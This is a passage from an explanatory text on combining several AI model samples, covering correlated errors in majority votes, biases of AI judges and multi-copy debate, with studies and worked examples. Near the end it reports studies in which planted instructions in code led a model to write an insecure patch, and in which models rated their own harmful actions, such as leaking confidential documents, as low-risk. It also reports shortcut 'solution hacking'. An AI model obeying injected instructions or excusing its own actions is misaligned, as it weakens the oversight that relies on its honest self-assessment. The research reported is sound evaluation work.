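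They took each batch of samples whose majority was wrong and set it aside. From the other batches on the same question, they estimated how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated batches of independent draws with those probabilities, kept the ones whose majority was wrong, and noted how large that majority was on average. The share of agreement that a fixed preference explains is

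*φ* = average majority in the simulated wrong batches / average majority in the real wrong batches

Zhang and colleagues first applied this to Ding's data. They report that when GPT-4.1's vote on a GPQA question was wrong, about 87% of its samples gave that wrong answer. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, the figure would be a little under 40%. A fixed preference would give about 79%, so it explains around nine tenths of the agreement. Across the GPT-4.1 models, *φ* ranged from 81% to 93% on GPQA and from 59% to 78% on AIME.

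For five models with openly available parameters, the researchers collected their own samples, in four batches of 32 per question. A fixed preference explained essentially all the agreement on both tests, with estimates from 100% to 106%. The excess over 100% is about what one would expect when estimating preferences from so few samples.

Differences between the prompts Ding's students wrote would explain GPT-4.1's result more simply than a link between its samples that other models' samples lack. If each prompt slightly changes the model's preference for certain answers, an average over other students' batches will understate how unevenly the answers in any one batch are distributed. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between batches, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data had. They acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of the model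 from that of the prompts.

A model's preferred answer can change with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of answer batches that different students had drawn from GPT-4.1-mini on the same question. The most common answer differed in 40% of pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even when at least 98% of a batch agreed, it differed in 17% of GPQA pairs. Rewording a question will therefore reveal some cases where copies agree on a wrong answer, which more samples from the same prompt would miss.

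### Juries made of one judge

Copies that judge other answers can agree with each other even more closely. Yang and colleagues, whose audit of AI judges supplied the beta-binomial test described earlier, sampled the same judge several times on 419 pairs of responses from an adversarial test called LLMBar. The error correlation between a judge's votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

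At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. That is why extra votes barely helped Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge. The correlations Yang and colleagues measured imply that if one of its votes is wrong, the next will be wrong 97% to 99% of the time. Juries of different models also did worse than the researchers' formula for independent voters predicted.

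### What other models add

Different models have different parameters, so they might also make different errors. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Kim and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap. They compared over 350 models and, as Zhang and colleagues report, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted a match only if the second model repeated the error in every sample, and their questions had free-text answers, which allow many different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

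The overlap in errors seems to grow as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even from different providers. It also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. If so, the most capable models gain the least from being combined with one another.

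In a legal test from October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

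The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%. Their vote scored almost ten points higher and beat 11 of the 15, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which models were good at Colombian law. But 15 independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would have a correct majority on 98% of questions, so shared errors removed most of the vote's potential gain.

The researchers also say that the collective "knows" the answer, noting that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if 15 models picked among four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models had knowledge a better procedure could find.

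Two models may fail together only because a question is hard. To separate that from a shared blind spot, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they took a question's difficulty *d* to be the share of the other 16 that got it wrong. From the difficulty they estimated each model's chance of failing, *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ. Their index is the average over all questions of

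(1 − *d*)ʷ (*Y*ᵢ*Y*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)

where *Y* is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't, and a larger *w* gives more weight to easy questions. If difficulty alone explains the shared failures, the index should be close to zero. A second measure asks whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than its popularity among the other models would predict.

Kuai and colleagues found statistically significant dependence by these measures. Judges that depended more on another model were also more likely to accept its wrong answers. Giving such judges less weight raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a plain majority vote. However, if nearly all 18 models share a misconception, the index attributes their failure to the question's difficulty rather than to dependence between them.

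Even systems that work quite differently can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared chat models acting as judges with Jev, a classifier that writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted verdict. The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated Jev's most confident errors 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. The researchers measured errors against human ratings, but on graded scales the AI judges agreed with one another more than with those ratings, so some of the "errors" may reflect noisy ratings or a scale that people and models read differently.

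A second model can still help on questions that split the first. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 questions about things a video implies without showing. A vote among the runs scored 77.4%, two questions below the 78.5% for a single call. Saluru then kept Gemini's answer wherever all three runs agreed and sent the other 31 questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the score to 82.0%. On a set of 1,001 questions, the same method scored 68.4%, compared with 67.0% for Gemini's best run.

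The gain is small partly because the method doesn't correct errors that all the runs share. In the larger set, Gemini's runs agreed on 794 of the 1,001 questions, and the other 207 went to Claude. The final answers were wrong on 316 questions. Even if Claude got all 207 of its questions wrong, 109 of the unanimous answers were also wrong, or about 14%. The true figure is probably much higher.

Using another model to check agreed answers may work better than adding its vote. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on the internal activity of both. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, this raised the detection score from 0.79 to 0.87. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, helped nearly as much as Llama-3.1-70B, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Such a classifier needs training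 questions with known answers, and it did worse on topics it hadn't been trained on.

### What unanimity is worth

Suppose copies of a model answer 100 questions. (The numbers are invented.) They all give the right answer on 60, all give the same wrong answer on 12 and split on the other 28. A unanimous verdict is then right 60 times out of 72, or 83%. In general, if *R* is the share of questions that are unanimous and right and *W* the share that are unanimous and wrong, a unanimous verdict is right with probability

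*R* / (*R* + *W*)

If the vote gets half of the 28 split questions right, it makes 26 errors in all, 14 on split questions and 12 on unanimous ones. A person who reviewed every split question and trusted the rest would miss nearly half the errors.

Correlated errors can make a unanimous verdict only slightly more reliable than a single vote. In the earlier example of three votes that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time if the votes are independent, but only 74% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

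Adding copies makes unanimous answers rarer but not necessarily much more reliable. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to 55 of the 60 questions that the copies unanimously got right, and to 10 of the 12 they unanimously got wrong. With enough copies, the copies will eventually disagree on all the other questions, leaving 65 unanimous answers, of which 55 (85%) are right. Adding more copies can't raise that percentage, because the model gives the same ten wrong answers every time.

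*R* and *W* also depend on how well the model handles the type of question. When GPT-4.1 agreed strongly on an answer to a GPQA question, the answer was right only 52% of the time. Bahuguna describes a more favourable case, in which Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different Zhang) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several rewordings of the same financial questions. The models got about nine in ten right, and 60% of their errors recurred with a consistency of at least 0.8. About 6% of all answers were therefore consistently wrong, so a consistent answer was right at most 94% of the time.

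If all ten copies had blamed overfishing for the loss of the cod, the fisheries agency would have needed *R* and *W* for questions about the causes of old ecological collapses. Nobody has an answer key for a large set of such questions. The agency could use a figure from an exam, but it would have to guess whether its question was more like GPQA or more like the financial test.

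## Asking another copy to judge between the answers

A judge can weigh evidence that a vote discards, such as the survey of diseased fish, so it can return a right answer that most of the copies missed, but it can also reject a right answer that most of them gave. The agency gains only if the judge corrects wrong majority answers more often than it overturns right ones.

### Running the judge

The agency starts a fresh copy to act as judge and gives it only the question, the candidate answers and the reasons for each. Software groups matching answers, as it would for a vote, and takes one sample to represent each group. The agency removes anything that shows who wrote an answer. It should probably also leave out the count of six, three and one, since the judge might follow the majority.

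A judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first, so the agency shows it each pair of answers in both orders. Three answers make three pairs, which take six calls, and *m* answers take *m*(*m* − 1) calls. If the verdict changes with the order, the agency records a tie, and the judge can also declare one. In both cases, the agency keeps whichever of the two answers had more votes. It also uses the vote if the judge's preferences form a circle, such as overfishing over warming, warming over the parasite and the parasite over overfishing.

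The agency asks the judge to give reasons before its verdict so that a person can check them, but asking for reasons doesn't reliably improve the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human labels on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Each judge compared the responses on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality. When the judges covered all five criteria in a single call, asking for reasons raised average agreement with the human labels by 1.4 points. That rise came entirely from three weak judges, which produced more usable verdicts when asked for reasons. When the judges used a separate call for each criterion, asking for reasons lowered agreement by 1.5 points.

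A judge's reasons also tend to support its verdict whether or not the verdict is right. The researchers showed people the judges' reasons without the responses and asked which response the judge had preferred. When the verdict was wrong, readers still inferred that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge chose well.

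AI judges declare ties much less often than people do. In 57% of the pairs where the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that differed from the human label, the judges had picked a winner where the person saw a tie. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that running one judge several times mainly reduces sampling noise, so it doesn't correct such tendencies.

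### When a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce

Some answers are easier to check than to find. One problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. Finding the primes takes some work, but checking a proposed answer mostly means multiplying six numbers. If nine copies give the wrong primes and one gives the right ones, a judge that multiplies carefully will pick the lone copy's answer.

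Ren and colleagues use the problem as an example of solution hacking, their term for getting the right answer by a shortcut around the reasoning that a problem was meant to test. The model they describe estimated that the primes must lie near 200,162, the sixth root of the product, and tried numbers in that range until the product matched. The rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. A judge should accept the primes if it is looking for the right answer but might reject them if it is looking for sound reasoning, so the agency has to tell it which to look for.

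A judge comparing proofs has to assess the reasoning, because the reasoning is the answer. This is harder than multiplying six numbers. The automatic judge that Ren and colleagues built found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed.

No calculation can settle the cod question either. The survey of diseased fish is evidence for a parasite, but the judge has to weigh it using the same general knowledge that led six copies to blame overfishing.

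A judge that can only choose among the candidates also needs one of them to be right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time, so a perfect judge would have gained 9.3 percentage points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was missing from more than half the sets of samples.

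### What overturning the majority costs

In an invented example, copies disagree on 400 questions, and the majority answer is right on 60% of them. One judge keeps 90% of the correct majority answers and replaces 40% of the wrong ones with the right answer. A second judge, which shares more of the copies' errors, corrects only 10% of the wrong ones.

| Procedure | Right majorities kept | Wrong majorities corrected | Verdicts right |
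|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 240 of 240 | 0 of 160 | 240 (60%) |
| Judge with few shared errors | 216 of 240 | 64 of 160 | 280 (70%) |
| Judge with many shared errors | 216 of 240 | 16 of 160 | 232 (58%) |

The judge with many shared errors does worse than the vote, although it keeps just as many right majorities as the other judge.

Let *m* be the share of contested questions on which the majority is right, *k* the share of right majorities that the judge keeps, and *c* the share of wrong majorities that it corrects. The judge's accuracy is

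*mk* + (1 − *m*)*c*

and it beats the vote when (1 − *m*)*c* is greater than *m*(1 − *k*), which means

*c* > (1 − *k*) × *m* / (1 − *m*)

A judge is most useful when the majority is often wrong, because it can then improve on the vote by correcting a smaller share of the wrong majorities. In the example, it has to correct more than 15% of them. If the majority were right on 80% of the questions, the same judge would have to correct more than 40% of the wrong ones, and if it were right on 90%, more than 90%.

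Ma and Zhang do the same calculation with counts. A rescue is when a method replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and a regression is when it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. The gain in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. The judge with few shared errors made 64 rescues and 24 regressions, a gain of 40 questions in 400, or 10 points. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so *c* can't exceed the share of wrong votes for which the right answer is available. In their data, that share was 43%.

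The agency could make the judge more cautious by accepting a minority answer only if several runs of the judge all favour it. That raises *k* but lowers *c*, and the judge may end up hardly changing anything.

At worst, the judge ignores the reasons and picks the answer it would have given on its own. It is then one more sample that can overrule all the others. On the long sum in the earlier example, a vote among 40 samples is right 99% of the time, while this kind of judge would be right 40% of the time. A judge is useful only if it learns something from the candidates that it would not have worked out from the question alone.

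### Tests on a model's own samples

In early attempts, a model reviewed its own work. Ma and Zhang cite Huang et al. (2024) and Stechly et al. (2024) as evidence that a model asked to reconsider its reasoning can keep its error. More recent tests sample several answers and compare the judge's choice with the result of a vote.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B produced twelve candidate answers per question, then acted as judge, scoring each one and returning the highest-scoring. This was less accurate than a vote among the same candidates on five tests and about level on two. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the judge was right on 62.2% of questions and the vote on 65.4%, while the right answer was among the candidates for 79.1%. On GPQA, the judge was right on 26.3%, barely above guessing, and the vote on 33.3%. The judge scored the candidates one at a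 time, so the result may not hold for a judge that compares them side by side.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, did let the judge see all the candidates together. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, read eight of its own solutions to a competition problem and wrote a final answer, which could differ from all eight. The researchers then trained it for this task with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The table's last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

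| Competition | Vote | Untrained judge | Trained judge | Right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

Without training, the judge did about as well as the vote. With training, it did better than the vote on all four competitions, although each has only 30 questions. The trained judge gained most when the leading answer had few votes. It also had to learn when to accept the majority answer. Training only on sets of answers in which the majority was wrong gave 64.2% on AIME 2024, hardly better than no training. The best results came from a mixture that also included sets in which the majority was right.

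The same experiments give some evidence that recognising a correct answer can be easier than producing one. On HMMT 2024, a single answer from Qwen3-1.7B was right 22% of the time. When the untrained small model read eight solutions by the larger Qwen3-8B, it was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a vote among those solutions. On the two AIME tests, however, it scored about two points below the vote.

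A judge helps most on puzzles whose answers are easy to check. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so arithmetic is enough to check an answer. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a specially trained verifier, rather than a plain copy of the model, cut the vote's selection error on Countdown from 24.7% to 3.1%. It gave no improvement where most samples were already right.

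Ma and Zhang also tried plain copies as judges. A copy examined each of the five leading answers four times, and overturned the vote only if it rejected the majority answer every time and accepted one alternative every time. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A different set-up looked better on GPQA Diamond. Extra copies saw the candidate answers before solving the question, and overturned the vote only if they unanimously preferred another answer. They overturned 13 of 792 votes, correctly each time. Some of those 13 votes were probably on the same question, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

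When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among the leading answers of a small DeepSeek model, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another. An agency with access to a stronger model may do better to ask it the original question. In Ma and Zhang's main experiment, combining a weaker model's vote with a stronger model's answers never clearly beat using the stronger model alone.

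The researchers' most reliable corrections came from running code. A model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and the researchers overturned the vote if at least six returned the same alternative. This corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In a smaller test, the researchers had the model predict what its programs would print instead of running them. The predictions never overturned a vote, while running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. That gain came from only five questions, but it suggests that the benefit came from running the code rather than from the model reconsidering the problem.

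### Favouring its own text or its own answer

A judge can favour text that reads like its own model's writing. It can also favour the answer it would have given, whoever wrote it. Studies of self-preference often measure these two biases together, but the biases have different consequences when every candidate answer comes from a copy of the judge.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. If recognition causes the preference, a copy should be a safer judge between answers from other copies than between a copy's answer and another model's, since the copies' answers all look equally familiar.

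A formula from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the Surface*, makes the argument precise. They treat the score that a judge gives an answer as its quality *Q* plus a bias *b*. The probability that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

σ(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂ + *b*₁ − *b*₂)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If *b* is a liking for the model's own style and both answers come from copies, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are about equal and cancel. Now add a term *a* for how far the judge already agrees with each answer, which is not in the original formula:

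σ(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂ + *b*₁ − *b*₂ + *a*₁ − *a*₂)

The copies gave different answers, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ don't cancel. Suppose the parasite answer is better than the overfishing answer by 1 unit. A judge with no prior opinion would choose the parasite answer 73% of the time. A judge that leans towards overfishing by 1.5 units would choose it only 38% of the time.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) reports the closest experimental test. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Mahbub and Feng concentrated on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. When they replaced two words of that answer with synonyms, the judges recognised it less often and chose the right answer more often, so style affected their judgments.

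Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers had the same style, as they would if both came from copies. The judges became more likely to prefer their own wrong answers, whereas the bias should have disappeared if style were its whole cause. They conclude that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with.

This supports the argument that a judge's preference for an answer remains when its preference for a style cancels out. The evidence is indirect, because the original answers came from different models and the rewriting may have changed more than the style. The style preference also may not cancel completely. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced self-preference to a preference for text that is more predictable to the model, and one copy's answer can be more predictable than another's.

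### How large self-preference is

Self-preference matters more if the agency adds answers from a second model or from its own scientists. Researchers measuring it must separate bias from quality, since a judge that rates its own answers higher may have written better ones.

Chen and colleagues used the combined verdicts of three other models as a reference. These verdicts matched human choices on 74 of 100 test pairs. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, but the three models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had underrated itself.

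*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, makes a similar correction using only the judges' scores. It takes the gap between a judge's average score for its own model and its average score for the other models, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. Suppose a judge gives its own model 7 and the other models 5, while the other judges give them 8 and 7. The judge's gap is 2 and the other judges' gap is 1, so its self-preference is 1 point. Grok 4.5's measured self-preference was a negligible 0.11. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other judge that scored its own work, ranked a model from the same developer second out of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

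After corrections of this kind, some judges, but not all, favour their own responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two reference models had scored as equally good. Several leading models strongly favoured their own responses even though they could reliably tell good ones from bad. Having a judge compare the responses on separate qualities, such as accuracy and depth, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

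Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' scores with human labels and found that judges favoured related models by 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings. The effect averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety. It also varied within a family, as GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but marked down those of an older GPT-4 by 7. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, adjusted for how strict each judge was and found modest leniency towards models of the same family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

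The choice of measure can even reverse the result for a single judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. One of them, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, because it marked those even more harshly.

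A judge that isn't told who wrote an answer could still recognise its own work by the writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges showed no significant self-preference when they didn't know who wrote the work and the analysis controlled for quality. Much of the raw gap between their ratings of their own work and of other models' work reflected quality. Kimi K2.6 rated its own work furthest above everyone else's, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best. Style can still affect the result, though. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same lively style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

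Larger models are not reliably fairer judges. In Chen and colleagues' tests, self-preference fell from 41.7 points for a tiny Qwen model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. But Yang and colleagues found that capable models were often at least as biased as weak ones. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model Mahbub and Feng tested, judged itself the winner in 73% of comparisons but won only 66%, while their weaker models underrated themselves.

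### Judging an action in the same conversation

A judge may also be lenient towards an action because the conversation presents it as something the judge has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from a preference for a certain style or answer by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared. In one condition, the user presented the action in a fresh context and asked for a rating. In the others, the model produced and rated the action in the same response, or the action appeared in the model's previous turn and the user then asked for a rating.

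One experiment had a model rate patches, or proposed fixes, for real software problems. The researchers ran the project's tests to find out which patches worked. In a fresh context, the model rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the patch was in the previous turn and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one response. It fell because ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones.

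The effect can be severe when the action is dangerous. In one setting, the researchers planted instructions in the code that led the model to write an insecure patch, and the model was five times as likely to approve that patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the conversation showed that it had leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

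Telling the judge that it wrote the patch hardly changed its ratings. The average usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. The judge was lenient when its own earlier turn contained the action, and most lenient when it had actually produced that action. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of other models' work can therefore miss this leniency. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, for example, all the formats scored 99%.

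The ten models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were short, so the results may not hold for newer models or longer tasks, but the remedy takes little effort. The agency should ask a fresh copy to choose between the answers, rather than one of the original ten, even though those have already read the documents. A fresh copy hasn't given an answer of its own. It could still be lenient if the copies shared an aim, but the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured doesn't depend on a shared aim.

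### Order and length

The order in which answers are shown still affects a judge when all the answers come from copies. Mikhailov and colleagues showed their twelve judges every pair of responses in both orders. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. In 15.0% of cases the judge preferred the first response both times, and in 4.2% it preferred the second both times.

Individual judges differ widely from the averages. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response both times in 45.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept about 87% of their verdicts after the swap, and GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second response. The agency can remove the advantage of coming first by treating every reversal as a tie, but if a judge reverses itself a third of the time, the question will often go back to the vote.

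Length is harder to correct for, since a longer answer may be better. On the same pairs, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer response no more often than people did when the two were within 25% of each other in length. When one was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer responses also differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

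If the copy that blamed a parasite wrote three pages and the others wrote one, the agency could ask for summaries of equal length before judging. It would have to make sure that the summary of the parasite answer still included the survey.

### Questions the judge would get wrong itself

When most copies give the same wrong answer, a judge with the same parameters will often give it too if asked the question directly. The judge's skill on such questions determines *c*, the share of wrong majorities it corrects. Its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that skill.

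Mahbub and Feng found that stronger judges were more accurate overall but lost more accuracy when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout across all comparisons but less accurate on those cases, even though the right answer was among those it was comparing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which used questions with checkable answers, also found that most of the harm from self-preference occurred where the judge was wrong, as Khullar and colleagues report. One hope behind debate is that seeing an argument against its own answer might help such a judge.

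Suppose a judge picks the right answer 90% of the time on questions it could have solved itself and 30% of the time on the rest. (These numbers are invented too.) On a test where it can solve 85% of the questions, it scores 81%. Suppose it then judges contested questions, and could have solved the ones where the majority is right but not the ones where the majority is wrong. It keeps 90% of the right majorities and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. By the condition derived above, it beats the vote only if the majority is right on fewer than 75% of the contested questions. That limit can't be worked out from the 81% score alone, so anyone testing a judge should report its accuracy separately for questions it gets wrong itself.

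## Letting the copies discuss until they agree

In a discussion, the copies see one another's answers, so the copy that found the survey of diseased fish can show it to the nine that didn't. When a judge decides instead, only the judge reads all the answers.

### Running a discussion

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the usual procedure in 2023. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe its steps, and most later work adds a vote at the end:

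1. Each copy answers the question separately.
2. Each copy gets the question again, along with every copy's latest answer, and gives a revised answer.
3. The copies repeat the second step until they agree or reach a fixed number of rounds.
4. Software takes a majority vote among the final answers.

Each round of discussion adds computation. If ten copies answer and then revise twice, the model produces 30 answers instead of the 10 needed for a plain vote. Each copy also reads the nine other answers in each round of revision, which makes 180 readings in all. A fair comparison would therefore give the plain vote more samples, but most studies don't do this.

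The next choice is which copies can read one another. All the copies can read one another, each can read only a few neighbours, or a central copy can read everything and write the update. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested all three arrangements with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The arrangement with a central copy did worst. With two rounds, it averaged 65.5% over seven tests, compared with 72.1% for a single copy working alone.

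Another choice is whether the copies share their reasons or only their answers. If they share only answers, the copy that blames a parasite can't show the others its survey, and they learn only that six of the ten copies blame overfishing. Sharing full reasons makes the prompts long. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) have a model summarise responses that don't fit in the prompt, and a summary could easily leave out the survey.

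### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not change each copy's expected belief in the right answer. Their model works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a copy's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.6.

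The copy then reads one answer from another copy with the same belief, and adds a matching ball to its urn. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the urn then holds four right balls out of six. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the urn holds three out of six. The average belief afterwards is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The same holds for any number of answers. If the urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them right, and the copy reads *n* answers from copies with the same belief, it expects *np* of them to be right. Its expected new belief is

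(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. Any one discussion can move the copies a long way towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

Discussion can make the final vote worse even when the average belief stays the same. If five copies each start with this urn, a vote before discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round in which every copy reads all five answers, a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time. All five urns have gained the same five balls, so when most of the first answers are wrong, every copy shifts toward the wrong answer.

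The theorem assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads. This is true if all the copies start out alike and all read one another. The assumption can fail if each copy reads only its neighbours, but when Choi and colleagues tested such an arrangement on logic questions, average accuracy still changed little from one round to the next.

A less obvious assumption is that every answer adds one ball, whatever reasons come with it. An answer backed by the survey of diseased fish therefore counts the same as a guess. The theorem leaves out the main reason to have the copies talk, which is that a copy with better reasons can persuade the others.

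### Discussion compared with a plain vote

In the experiments, which used full responses with reasons, the plain vote usually scored higher than discussion. Averaged over the seven tests, a vote among five Qwen copies scored 76.9%, while the best of nine kinds of discussion scored 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

For Qwen, the whole gap comes from two mathematics tests. On simple arithmetic, the vote scored 99% before discussion, 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. Wrong totals tend to differ from one another, so the correct total usually wins a vote, but discussion removed that advantage. On the other five tests, all multiple choice, the best discussion beat the vote by about a point. For Llama, the vote stayed slightly ahead on those five. Three copies of GPT-4, also an old model by now, scored within about 1.5 points of the vote on four tests, however long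 they discussed.

These results don't fit the theorem perfectly. Average accuracy should have stayed level, but Qwen's fell on the logic questions from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. Something in the exchange made the answers worse, and the urn model doesn't account for it.

Choi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust some of the early successes. When they extracted answers with the software from earlier work, discussion scored 75.3% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion had come from answers that the software failed to read.

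They then tried to make the discussion favor correct answers. Discussion would easily beat the vote if copies never abandoned a right answer once they had given it, but enforcing that rule requires an answer key. A practical substitute, which imitates the vote, has each copy keep its answer whenever it matches the current majority. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the vote's score.

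### When one good response can win

Hu and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful result by changing what a copy does with the responses it reads. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set their theorem beside Choi's. In Hu's model, a copy weighs possible explanations of the question by asking how well each one accounts for what the other copies wrote. The weight of an explanation *θ* is proportional to

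P(*θ*) × P(question | *θ*) × Πⱼ P(response *j* | *θ*)

where Πⱼ means multiplying over all the responses. One response can now outweigh several others.

In the cod example, leaving out the warming answers, suppose a copy starts out undecided between overfishing and the parasite. Six responses blame overfishing in general terms, and each is 1.5 times as likely to appear if overfishing is the true cause. The response with the survey is 100 times as likely to appear if the parasite is the true cause. Together, the six favour overfishing by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, so the overall odds favour the parasite by roughly 9 to 1. But if the copy treats each of the six as favouring overfishing by 3 to 1, their combined odds are 729 to 1, and the overall odds favour overfishing by about 7 to 1.

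The multiplication counts the six responses as separate pieces of evidence about the cod. If none of the copies found anything new, a careful reader would count the responses as little more than one piece of evidence.

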